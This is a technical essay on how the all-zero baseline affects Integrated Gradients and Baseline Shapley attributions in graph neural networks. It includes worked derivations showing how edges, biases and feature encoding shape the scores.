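# The all-zero baseline in attribution for graph neural networks

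## What a baseline is, and how a graph network reads its input

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and the output might be a toxicity score. Attribution methods try to explain the output by giving each part of the input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed. Many of them compare the actual input with a reference input, called the baseline, which is usually a vector of zeros. An all-zero photograph is a black picture, but an all-zero molecule usually keeps all its bonds while every atom loses its description. It is not obvious that this is the right way to represent the absence of a molecule.

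### Why attribution needs a comparison

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the idea that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A driver who blames an icy road for a crash, for example, has in mind the same trip on a dry road.

A neural network cannot take a missing value as input, because it reads a list of numbers of fixed length and every position must hold some number. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one can therefore only simulate absence by putting in a chosen value. That value is always ambiguous, because a real input could have it. A zero for blood pressure might mean that nobody took the measurement. But if the analyst has standardised the data so that each feature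 has a mean of zero, the same zero describes a patient with average blood pressure. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls the all-zero vector standard practice and notes that it equals the average input when the data are standardised this way.

The gradient can be computed without a baseline, but it measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, not how much the feature contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a toy model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is useful to someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second only \$10,000, so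 the first now ranks higher. These contributions are measured against having invested nothing, which is a zero baseline.

Gradients can also miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although only $x$ could have raised the output to 1.

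### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around the flat spots by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $f$ is the model's output as a single number, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values for feature $i$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, a point moves along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

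The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient with respect to that feature, so integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output. The attributions therefore leave out $f(x')$, the model's output at the baseline.

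*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) includes an example that is easy to work by hand. The function is $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+x_2)^3$, the input is $(5,1)$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The gradient is $3(x_1+x_2)^2$ for both features. At position $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline to the input, the point is $(5\alpha,\alpha)$, so the gradient is $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 36. Feature 1 changes by 5, so its attribution is $5 \times 36 = 180$, and feature 2 changes by 1, so its attribution is 36. The total is 216, which equals $6^3 - 0$, as completeness requires.

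If we keep the function and the input but move the baseline to $(5,0)$, feature 1 has the same value in the baseline and the input. Its attribution drops from most of the total to 0, and feature 2 gets $6^3 - 5^3 = 91$. IG always gives exactly zero to a feature whose value is the same in both, however much the model depends on it.

In practice one replaces the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking the sum of the attributions against $f(x)-f(x')$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small fixed number of points gives the integral exactly for graph networks built entirely from polynomial operations. This removes the numerical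 error, but the attributions still depend on the baseline.

### Baseline Shapley

The other attribution rule that matters for graphs comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 scheme divides a joint payoff among players: let the players arrive one at a time in random order, record how much each one adds on arrival, and average over all orders. To use it on a model, one has to define the payoff of an incomplete team, and this is where the baseline returns. Sundararajan and Najmi give the name Baseline Shapley to the version with

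$$v(S) = f(x_S;\; x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of those that have arrived, and $f$ receives the real values for $S$ and the baseline values for the rest. Averaging over orders gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$s_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

In the earlier example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, changing feature 1 from 0 to 5 first raises the output from 0 to 125, and changing feature 2 from 0 to 1 then adds 91. In the other order, feature 2 adds 1 and feature 1 then adds 215. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 contributes 170 and feature 2 contributes 46. These also sum to 216, but IG gives 180 and 36.

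The gap can be much wider when a model's output requires two features at once. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller value, while averaging over feature orders gives each feature one half. They call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

The two methods also evaluate the model on different inputs. For an image with a black baseline, IG uses dimmer copies of the whole image, while Baseline Shapley uses copies in which some pixels keep their original values and the others are black. If a molecule's features mark each atom's type with a 1, both methods evaluate the network on inputs that don't occur in chemistry, such as atoms with a carbon value of 0.4 for IG and molecules in which some atoms have no type for Baseline Shapley.

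Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result for each method, and apart from technical conditions the two sets of axioms differ in only one. IG satisfies proportionality, meaning that attributions are proportional to feature values (hence 180 to 36, or 5 to 1) when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. These theorems are no guide to choosing a baseline, since both methods take $x'$ as given. One axiom common to both sets is even a reason not to treat zero as special. It requires attributions to stay the same when units change, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided the baseline is converted along with the input. A baseline of 0°C becomes 32°F, so using zero on both scales compares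 the input with two different temperatures.

### What the 2017 paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues give two conditions for a baseline. The output at the baseline should be near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output and readers can interpret them without considering the baseline. The baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal". They add this second condition because a tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a picture of a microscope can drive the score for "elephant" to zero. That picture would meet the first condition, but attributions computed against it could include artefacts of the perturbed image. A black image meets both conditions, as does an image of random noise, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

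Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros for text for a different reason. A text network turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. They acknowledge that the all-zero embedding corresponds to no word and so is not a valid input. But they observe that unimportant words tend to end up with short embedding vectors after training, so a word's embedding approaches zero as the word becomes unimportant. This is a decent argument for learned embeddings, but it does not carry over directly to a molecule whose atoms come with a hand-made code of ones and zeros, because the vector for an atom's type has length 1 whether or not the atom matters.

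Ancona and colleagues give a more general reason. If a network has no biases (constants added at each layer) and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero. With biases, the output is often still close to zero, so they call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". Others have used averages or random draws. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral reference point rarely exists, and that switching between zero, mean and median can therefore change the whole logic of an explanation.

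The 2017 paper also applied IG to a molecule, using a network from earlier work on drug screening. The network took features for atoms and for pairs of atoms. A pair's features recorded either the type of bond between the two atoms or their distance apart in the graph. The baseline set all these features to zero. For one active molecule, bonded pairs received 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs together received −3%. Because this network received bonds as features, the baseline removed them along with the atom types. The networks described next receive bonds separately from the features.

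### A graph as two matrices

In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) write a graph network as a function $f(X,A)$. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's features, such as an atom's type. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, and each entry is 1 if an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and 0 otherwise. Together the nodes and edges make up the graph's structure.

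Ethanol without its hydrogens is a chain of three atoms, carbon–carbon–oxygen. With one column for "carbon" and one for "oxygen", the matrices are

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

To apply IG to such a network, one chooses a baseline matrix $X'$ and moves in a straight line from $X'$ to $X$. Each entry of $X$ gets an attribution. Feng and colleagues add up the attributions in each row to get a score for the node, which leaves the total unchanged and so preserves completeness. The matrix $A$ is a fixed part of $f$, so it doesn't change along the line and gets no attribution.

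This matters because a graph network can get information from the edges as well as from $X$. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) describes a test in which random noise replaced every node feature in a dataset. A graph network kept its full accuracy, while two models that used only the features fell to near chance. About 78% of the edges in that dataset join nodes of the same class, so a node's neighbours indicate its label. This is only one dataset, and a favourable one, but it shows that the edges can supply the information needed to classify the nodes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for attributions on graphs to account for the adjacency structure as well as the node features.

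### One layer of message passing

A graph network combines $X$ and $A$ by message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give a formula for one layer that covers all the common designs. With slightly simpler notation it is

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big(h_v,\; \operatorname*{AGG}_{u\to v}\; c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u,h_v)\Big).$$

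The state $h_v$ of node $v$ starts as the node's row of $X$. In each layer, every neighbour $u$ sends $v$ a message $\psi(h_u,h_v)$, which the layer multiplies by a coefficient $c_{uv}$. The aggregator AGG, such as a sum or a mean, merges the incoming messages into one vector, and the function $\phi$ combines that vector with the node's old state. After $k$ layers, a node's state depends on everything within $k$ edges of it. For a prediction about the whole graph, a final step, the readout, merges the states of all nodes, often by adding them.

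The designs differ mainly in the coefficient and the aggregator.

The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced, uses a plain sum with every coefficient equal to 1:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u} h_u\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it keeps track of how many neighbours of each kind there are. A mean keeps only the proportions. An atom with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour looks the same to a mean over neighbours as an atom with two of each.

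Kipf and Welling's Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) adds an edge from every node to itself, then weights the message from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's degree, its number of edges including the one to itself. These weights depend only on the adjacency matrix $A$. Xu and colleagues describe the GCN as taking a mean, which is a simplification.

In the Graph Attention Network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the coefficients depend on the node states too. A small learned function gives each neighbour a score $e_{uv}$ based on the states at both ends, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

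$$c_{uv} = \frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{kv})}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, so each neighbour's weight depends on which others are present.

The middle carbon of ethanol shows the differences. The vectors below are what it aggregates in the first layer, including its own features but omitting all learned weight matrices.

| Rule | Coefficient on each message | Middle carbon collects (carbon, oxygen) |
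|---|---|---|
| GIN, with $\epsilon = 0$ | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Mean | 1 / number of messages | (0.67, 0.33) |
| GCN | $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ | (0.74, 0.41) |
| GAT | softmax of learned scores | (0.67, 0.33) if all scores are equal |

### What "nothing" can mean on a graph

An analyst has to decide what an absent part looks like both when choosing a baseline and when scoring an explanation. Fidelity, one such score, measures how much the model's output changes when one removes the parts identified in the explanation, or keeps only those parts. The two versions are often labelled Fid+ and Fid−, but the labels are not used consistently. Di Mauro and colleagues use Fid+ for removing the identified parts, while *QGShap* (2025) uses it for keeping them. Both versions require removing parts of the graph, which can be done in several ways.

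The usual zero baseline sets all the node features to zero and leaves the graph's structure unchanged. For ethanol, $X$ becomes a block of zeros and $A$ stays the same, so the network receives a chain of three atoms whose features are all zero. Feature masking replaces the features of only some nodes, with zeros or any other baseline value. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use feature masking to compute Baseline Shapley with nodes as the players. In their method, an absent atom keeps its bonds and takes on the average features of the molecule's atoms.

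One can leave both matrices unchanged and set the messages to zero. Every atom keeps its type, and the network still counts every bond, for example when a GCN computes degrees, but no information passes along the bonds. Zeroing the messages on selected edges is called message suppression.

Edge deletion removes the bonds from $A$, and the network then recomputes whatever depends on them. Ethanol without edges is two carbons and an oxygen with no connection between them. The full molecule differs from this baseline only in its bonds, and from the three blank atoms only in its atom types.

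Finally, one can remove nodes along with their edges. Removing every node leaves an empty graph, on which a readout that sums node states gives zero and one that averages them divides zero by zero. Removing only some nodes leaves a fragment. Muschalik and colleagues considered using fragments instead of masking but decided against it, arguing that a network trained on whole molecules performs poorly on isolated pieces.

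For some networks these operations give the same result. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of molecular networks by hand so that each message is a product of a term from the sender, a term from the receiver and a term from the bond. A blank atom makes the product zero, so it neither sends nor receives messages. As long as no bias is positive, the network then computes the same result as if the atom were absent, and its output for a molecule of blank atoms is exactly 0. Ordinary training does not guarantee that blank atoms make messages zero or that no bias is positive.

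## What zero features leave in the network: derivations

Two limits of a zero baseline follow from the formulas for IG and message passing, without training a network. The baseline leaves edges in place that can still affect the output, and zero may be a meaningful feature value.

### Features that are already zero

With a zero baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the IG formula is $x_i$, so a feature whose value is 0 always gets an attribution of 0. Baseline Shapley also gives such a feature 0, because replacing a zero with a zero never changes the output. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where IG with a black baseline mostly fails to highlight objects whose pixels are dark.

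The problem is more common in molecules. A one-hot code for atom types has a 1 for the atom's type and 0 everywhere else, so with ten types, nine entries are zero. IG with an all-zero baseline gives those entries no credit, so it can credit an atom for being oxygen but can't credit it for not being carbon.

Suppose all molecules consist of carbon and oxygen, and two networks both count the oxygen atoms. The first adds up the oxygen column. The second takes 1 for every atom and subtracts the carbon column. They agree on every molecule, and both give 1 for ethanol. But with a zero baseline, IG on the first network gives the oxygen a score of 1 and the carbons 0, while on the second it gives the oxygen 0 and each carbon −1. The second network's output at the baseline is 3, since none of the three blank atoms is marked as carbon, and the scores correctly account for the fall from 3 to 1. The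 two networks differ only on inputs that are not molecules, such as the zero baseline.

If an atom's features are all zero, the whole atom gets no score, as happens to an oxygen atom in one of the networks with hand-set weights described below.

This matters less for some datasets. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses IG with a zero baseline to find the features a node classifier relies on for each class. It calls zero natural for features that record which words a text contains, because there 0 means that the word is absent. To test the method, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial yes/no feature that was 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the nodes outside it, then trained a new network. The added feature ranked among the top three for its class in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. This is good evidence that a zero baseline can find features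 whose presence matters. But for the other classes, the useful evidence is that the feature is absent, and IG gives the feature no attribution at nodes where it is 0, so it can enter another class's profile only through the few nodes where it is 1.

### Zero depends on the encoding

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that one can move zero to a different place in the data without changing a network's predictions. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$ before its activation function. If we add a constant vector $m$ to every input and replace the bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, the neuron computes

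$$w^\top(x+m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b ,$$

exactly as before. The later layers receive the same values, so the outputs and gradients stay the same.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, which are white strokes on a black background. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with values from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the images correctly, but IG with a zero baseline gave them different attributions. This is because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline. Zero means black in the first encoding, so the background gets no attribution, and white in the second, so the strokes get none.

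Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline solved the problem for this shift, because that value moves with the data, but it did not work for every shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to all the images and corrected the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the IG attributions with either baseline. They also made a drawing of a cat appear as the explanation of a digit. For IG, this happens because the baseline stays fixed while the data move, although Kindermans and colleagues present it as a failure of the attribution methods. If one adds $m$ to the baseline as well, the difference $x - x'$ and the gradients along the line stay the same, and so do the attributions.

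The same ambiguity can go unnoticed in ordinary work. Ancona and colleagues coded the background of their digit images as −1 and the strokes as 1, so their zero baseline was a uniform grey. For one network, IG gave high attributions to the empty middle of a handwritten 0, a region that is plausibly a clue to the digit. If the background had been coded as 0, IG would have given those pixels attributions of exactly zero.

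The meaning of zero for an atom depends on how its type is encoded. In a one-hot code, a row of zeros is an atom with no type. If the molecules contain only carbon and oxygen, a single column with 0 for carbon and 1 for oxygen holds the same information. The zero baseline is then a molecule made entirely of carbon, and IG gives carbon atoms no attribution. If the analyst standardises the one-hot columns instead, zero is the average atom, which is 70% carbon and 30% oxygen in a dataset where 70% of the atoms are carbon.

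A single feature vector can also mix these meanings. *Molecular Graph Convolutions* (Kearnes, McCloskey and colleagues, 2016) combines binary, integer and decimal features, including the partial electric charge on each atom. Zeros in every type column leave the atom's type unspecified, but zero is a valid partial charge, so the all-zero vector describes an atom of unknown type with no partial charge.

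On a graph, the bias correction that Kindermans and colleagues used does not always work. Suppose we add $m$ to the features of every node. If a node takes the mean over its neighbours, the mean also rises by $m$, and one bias can cancel the change everywhere. If it takes the sum, as in GIN, the sum rises by $m$ times the number of messages. This number differs between nodes, so no single bias can cancel the change. A constant feature is therefore not neutral in a summing network, because it gives each node information about how many neighbours it has.

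### The edges still affect the output

Setting all features to zero makes all nodes identical at the start, but they may differ after message passing. If the first layer has a bias, it can give each node a nonzero state, and the next layer can sum those states over the edges.

A small network shows how this works. The calculation is a constructed illustration, not a published result. Each node has a single feature $x_v$, and the network has two layers:

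$$h_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1+\sum_u x_u\Big),\qquad g_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_u h_u\Big),\qquad f=\sum_v g_v .$$

The sums over $u$ include node $v$ and its neighbours. All weights are 1, the first layer has a bias of 1, and the readout adds the final node states.

With all features at zero, every node has state 1 after the first layer. After the second layer, each node's state is therefore 1 plus its number of neighbours. On a path with three nodes and two edges, the states are 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 7. On a triangle, which has three nodes and three edges, each state is 3, for a total of 9. For any graph, this network's output at the zero baseline is the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges.

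With all features set to 1, the first layer gives 3, 4 and 3 on the path, and the second gives 7, 10 and 7, for an output of 24. On the triangle, the first layer gives 4 for every node and the second gives 12, for an output of 36.

No sum becomes negative between the baseline and the input, so the ReLUs have no effect and the output is linear in the features. The gradient with respect to a node's feature is then the number of two-step walks that start at the node, where staying in place counts as a step. There are 5 such walks from each end of the path and 7 from the middle. Since each feature rises from 0 to 1, the IG attributions are also 5, 7 and 5. They add up to $17 = 24-7$, as completeness requires. On the triangle each node gets 9, for a total of $27 = 36-9$. Because the output is linear in the features, Baseline Shapley gives the same scores.

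All the nodes have the same feature value, so the differences between 5, 7 and 9 come entirely from the edges. Adding the third edge raises the output by 12. The node feature scores rise by 10 in total, and the baseline output rises by the other 2. That 2 is missing from the scores because, by completeness, they sum to the output minus the baseline output.

Sahoo and Mishra's general form for the linear case explains this result. They write the output for a class as $a^\top x + b$, where the coefficients $a$ depend on the graph. The IG attribution of feature $i$ is then $a_i x_i$, the product of a coefficient from the graph and a feature value from the node. In the example above, $b$ also depends on the graph.

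The aggregation rule determines how much the edges affect the baseline output. The table repeats the calculation for three rules, keeping the first-layer bias of 1 and the summed readout.

| Aggregation over a node and its neighbours | Output with zero features: path, triangle | Output with all features 1: path, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7, 9 | 24, 36 |
| GCN weights | 2.97, 3 | 5.94, 6 |
| Mean | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

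The mean gives the same output on both graphs because the average of identical values is that value, however many neighbours a node has. Xu and colleagues use this argument to show that networks with mean or max aggregation cannot detect any structure when all node features are equal. A zero baseline therefore does remove the effect of the edges on the baseline output of a network that takes means, but the feature scores still depend on the edges. IG gives 0.86, 1.28 and 0.86 on the path, because the middle node enters more averages, whereas each node gets 1 on the triangle.

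Trained networks can make heavy use of structure when the features are uninformative. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature in REDDIT-BINARY, a set of social network graphs. A GIN classified 92.4% of the test graphs correctly, while a similar network with mean aggregation got 50.0%, which is chance for two classes. Applying IG with a zero baseline to this GIN would assign scores to features that are the same at every node, so differences between the scores could come only from the structure.

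*Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features* (2023) proves that when hidden node features determine which edges form, a graph neural network can recover those features from the edges alone, even if the input features are uninformative. The result is about what such networks can compute, so it does not establish what a particular trained network does when its input features are zero.

A network may also use the edges when the task does not require them. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) compares two training runs of the same architecture, one on the given graphs and one on the same data with all edges removed. The network trained with edges could have learned the same solution as the one trained without them, but it was less accurate, which suggests that it had overfitted to the graph structure. So edges may affect the output at the zero baseline even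 when the correct labels don't depend on them.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) object more strongly in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, calling the move from zero features to $X$ "ill-posed" for a graph structure because a discrete graph has no straight lines. This seems overstated, since the straight line runs through the feature matrix, which is continuous, and the integral is well defined with $A$ held fixed. However, the calculation doesn't compare the graph with a different structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the baseline $x'$ because attributions depend on it. For graphs, the report should also state what happens to the edges.

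The dependence of node scores on structure can even be useful. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a second version of the molecular network and found that several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the atom features with the atom-pair features, so atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed equally. The scores thus showed that the network was ignoring part of the structure. But when scores differ between atoms, one can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference is due to the atoms' features and how much to their positions.

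### Features first or edges first

One remedy is to remove both the features and the edges, and to give each its share of the change in output. For the path in the worked example, this requires two more outputs. Without edges, each node only adds its own feature to the bias, so the output for the three nodes is 3 when their features are zero and 6 when their features are 1.

| | Features 0 | Features 1 |
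|---|---|---|
| No edges | 3 | 6 |
| Two edges (path) | 7 | 24 |

Removing both the features and the edges lowers the output from 24 to 3, a total change of $24 - 3 = 21$. If we remove the features first, the output falls to 7, and removing the edges then takes it to 3, so the features' share is 17 and the edges' share is 4. If we remove the edges first, the output falls to 6, and removing the features then takes it to 3, so the features' share is 3 and the edges' share is 18. Both calculations satisfy completeness because the shares sum to 21.

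The difference comes from an interaction between features and edges. Adding features to the nodes without edges raises the output by 3, and adding edges to the blank nodes raises it by 4. Adding both raises it by 21, so 14 of the increase requires both, because an edge can carry a feature to a neighbour only if the feature is present. The usual zero baseline removes the features first, so it attributes the whole interaction to them.

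Averaging over the two orders, as in Shapley's scheme, would give the features 10 and the edges 11. This splits the interaction equally, which is a convention and not a property of the network. In networks such as a GCN, the result also depends on whether "no edges" means deleting the edges, as it does here, or suppressing their messages. Di Mauro and colleagues instead put a gate on each edge and integrate as the gates open, which gives the edges their own scores.

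### When zero does remove the bonds

Sundararajan and colleagues explained a molecular network that received bonds as features of atom pairs, so their zero baseline also set the bond features to zero. Kearnes and colleagues introduced this design, which updates an atom by applying a learned function to each pair that contains it and adding up the results. If the network uses all pairs, molecules with the same number of atoms have the same arrangement of pairs. In that case, setting all features to zero removes the information about which atoms are bonded, so the baseline reasonably represents missing structure.

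Even then, some information can remain. If the learned function has a positive bias, each blank pair adds a constant, so an atom's state can depend on the number of atoms in the molecule. Kearnes and colleagues also tested versions that use only pairs within a certain distance along the graph. In these versions, the list of pairs depends on the bonds and stays the same when the pair features become zero. With positive biases, such a network can again count the atoms near each atom.

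Whether a baseline removes the bonds thus depends on where the input stores them. In a standard message-passing network, a list records which atoms are joined, and bond types may be stored separately as edge features. Setting the bond types to zero makes single and double bonds indistinguishable but leaves both in the list.

Matuszek and colleagues set node and edge features to zero together in the networks whose weights they chose by hand. IG then moves both sets of features from zero to their actual values along a single line, and both receive attributions. The researchers justify this baseline by pointing out that all 14 of their networks predict that no pattern is present when all features are zero. This check is convincing because blank atoms in those networks send no messages. A neutral prediction would be weaker evidence for a network with unknown internal workings, since positive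 and negative effects of the structure could cancel.

### The argument from zero output

The main mathematical defence of the zero baseline is Ancona and colleagues' point that a network without biases outputs zero for a zero input. The argument applies to the graph networks introduced earlier because, without biases, zero features produce zero messages in every layer, whatever the edges.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show that removing the biases has another advantage. With activation functions such as ReLU, multiplying the whole input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$ too. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, except possibly at zero itself, and the integral reduces to

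$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One gradient calculation replaces the average over many points. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy in the two application areas they tested. The formula also holds for a GCN or GIN with ReLUs and no biases, because their aggregation coefficients don't depend on the features. It doesn't generally hold for a GAT, because the attention weights change as the features grow, although the output at zero is still zero.

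Removing the bias from the path-and-triangle network tests the defence. With zero features, the output is now 0 on both graphs. With all features at 1, it is 17 on the path and 27 on the triangle. IG still gives 5, 7 and 5 to the nodes of the path and 9 to each node of the triangle. The scores now add up to the whole output, but the entire effect of the third edge, an increase of 10, is in the scores for node features.

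The order of removal still matters. Without edges, three nodes whose features are 1 give an output of 3. On the path, removing the edges first lowers the output from 17 to 3, so the edges get 14 and the features get 3. Removing the features first gives them all 17 and the edges nothing. In a network without biases, the edges get nothing on every graph if the features are removed first, because the output is then already zero and removing edges cannot change it. The defence solves the problem of a nonzero baseline output, but it gives the features all the credit.

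Many graph networks do have biases. Sahoo and Mishra note that GCNConv, a standard software implementation of the GCN layer, includes one by default. Xu and colleagues used batch normalisation on every hidden layer, which rescales values using averages from the training data and usually adds a learned constant, so it can have the same effect as a bias. But the layers that Feng and colleagues define for their polynomial network contain no added constants, so they turn zero features into zero states on any graph. Their zero-feature baseline is therefore at least neutral in this sense.

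If a network has biases, one can still check whether its output at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. For images of a fixed size this takes a single calculation, because they all share the same black image as their baseline. Graphs have no common baseline, because each keeps its own edges when its features are set to zero, so one has to repeat the check for every graph. For example, if the readout in the original path-and-triangle network also subtracts 7, the baseline output is 0 for the path of three nodes, 2 for the triangle and 21 for a path of ten nodes. One can also train a network to give a neutral output for a blank "null molecule", as in one of the molecular experiments described below.

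The result of the check also depends on which output one explains. A classifier usually produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Without biases, zero features make all the logits 0, and the softmax turns these into equal probabilities, which are 0.5 each when there are two classes. If the network gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being toxic, only 0.4 is left to divide among its atoms, even though the baseline is exactly neutral in terms of logits.

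## Two ways to remove an edge: derivations

IG with a zero baseline for node features does not score edges. Scoring them requires an edge baseline too, and the obvious choice is the same graph with every edge removed. But in many graph networks there are two ways to remove an edge, and they give different outputs.

### A gate on each edge

An edge is either present or absent, but IG needs a continuous line from the baseline to the input. Di Mauro and colleagues create one by giving each edge $e$ a gate $g_e$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge works normally, and at 0 it carries nothing. The node features keep their actual values while all the gates rise together from 0 to 1. Because each gate changes by exactly 1, the attribution of an edge is just the average gradient along the line:

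$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)}{\partial g_e}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_e \mathrm{IG}_e = f(\mathbf{1}) - f(\mathbf{0}).$$

Here $f(\mathbf 1)$ is the output for the intact graph and $f(\mathbf 0)$ is the output with every gate closed. The integral can be harder to approximate than it is for images. In an experiment on trained networks, Di Mauro and colleagues used between 100 and 6,400 points on the line to keep the error in completeness below 5%.

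Software usually stores an undirected edge as two arcs, one for each direction. Each arc can have its own gate, and adding the two arcs' scores gives the edge's score without changing the total. Closing only one gate still lets messages flow the other way.

In the earlier worked example of a three-node path, the network outputs 24 with both edges and 6 with neither when all features are 1. The edges share the difference of 18, and by symmetry each gets 9. The edges received the same 18 when we removed them before the features, so a zero baseline for edges gives them the whole interaction between features and edges.

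One can also raise the features and open the gates at the same time. If every feature has the value $a$ and every gate the value $g$, the output on the path is

$$3 + 3a + 4g + 8ag + 6ag^2 .$$

As $a$ and $g$ rise together from 0 to 1, IG attributes 9 to the features and 12 to the edges. Averaging over the two orders of removal gave 10 and 11. The edges' share is larger under IG because the last term describes features that cross two edges in a row, and IG credits the edges for both crossings.

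### Where the gate acts

In this network the gate can only multiply the message, because nothing else depends on the edge. In a GCN, the edge also counts towards the degrees of the nodes at its ends, and the degrees set the weight of every message. The gate can act before the network computes the degrees or after:

$$\text{before: } \frac{g_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u(g)\,d_v(g)}}\ \text{ with }\ d_v(g) = 1+\sum_u g_{uv}, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{g_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} .$$

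Closing a gate that acts before normalisation is edge deletion. The degrees fall, and the node's other messages gain weight. Closing a gate that acts afterwards is message suppression, which leaves all the other weights as they were. (GraphMask, a method described later, learns gates that act on messages.)

The same choice arises with attention. If the gate multiplies $\exp(e_{uv})$ inside the softmax, setting the gate to zero rescales the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. If it multiplies the message after the softmax, the remaining weights stay the same and sum to less than 1. Multiplying the raw score $e_{uv}$ by zero would not remove the edge, because $\exp(0)=1$ and the neighbour would still receive some attention.

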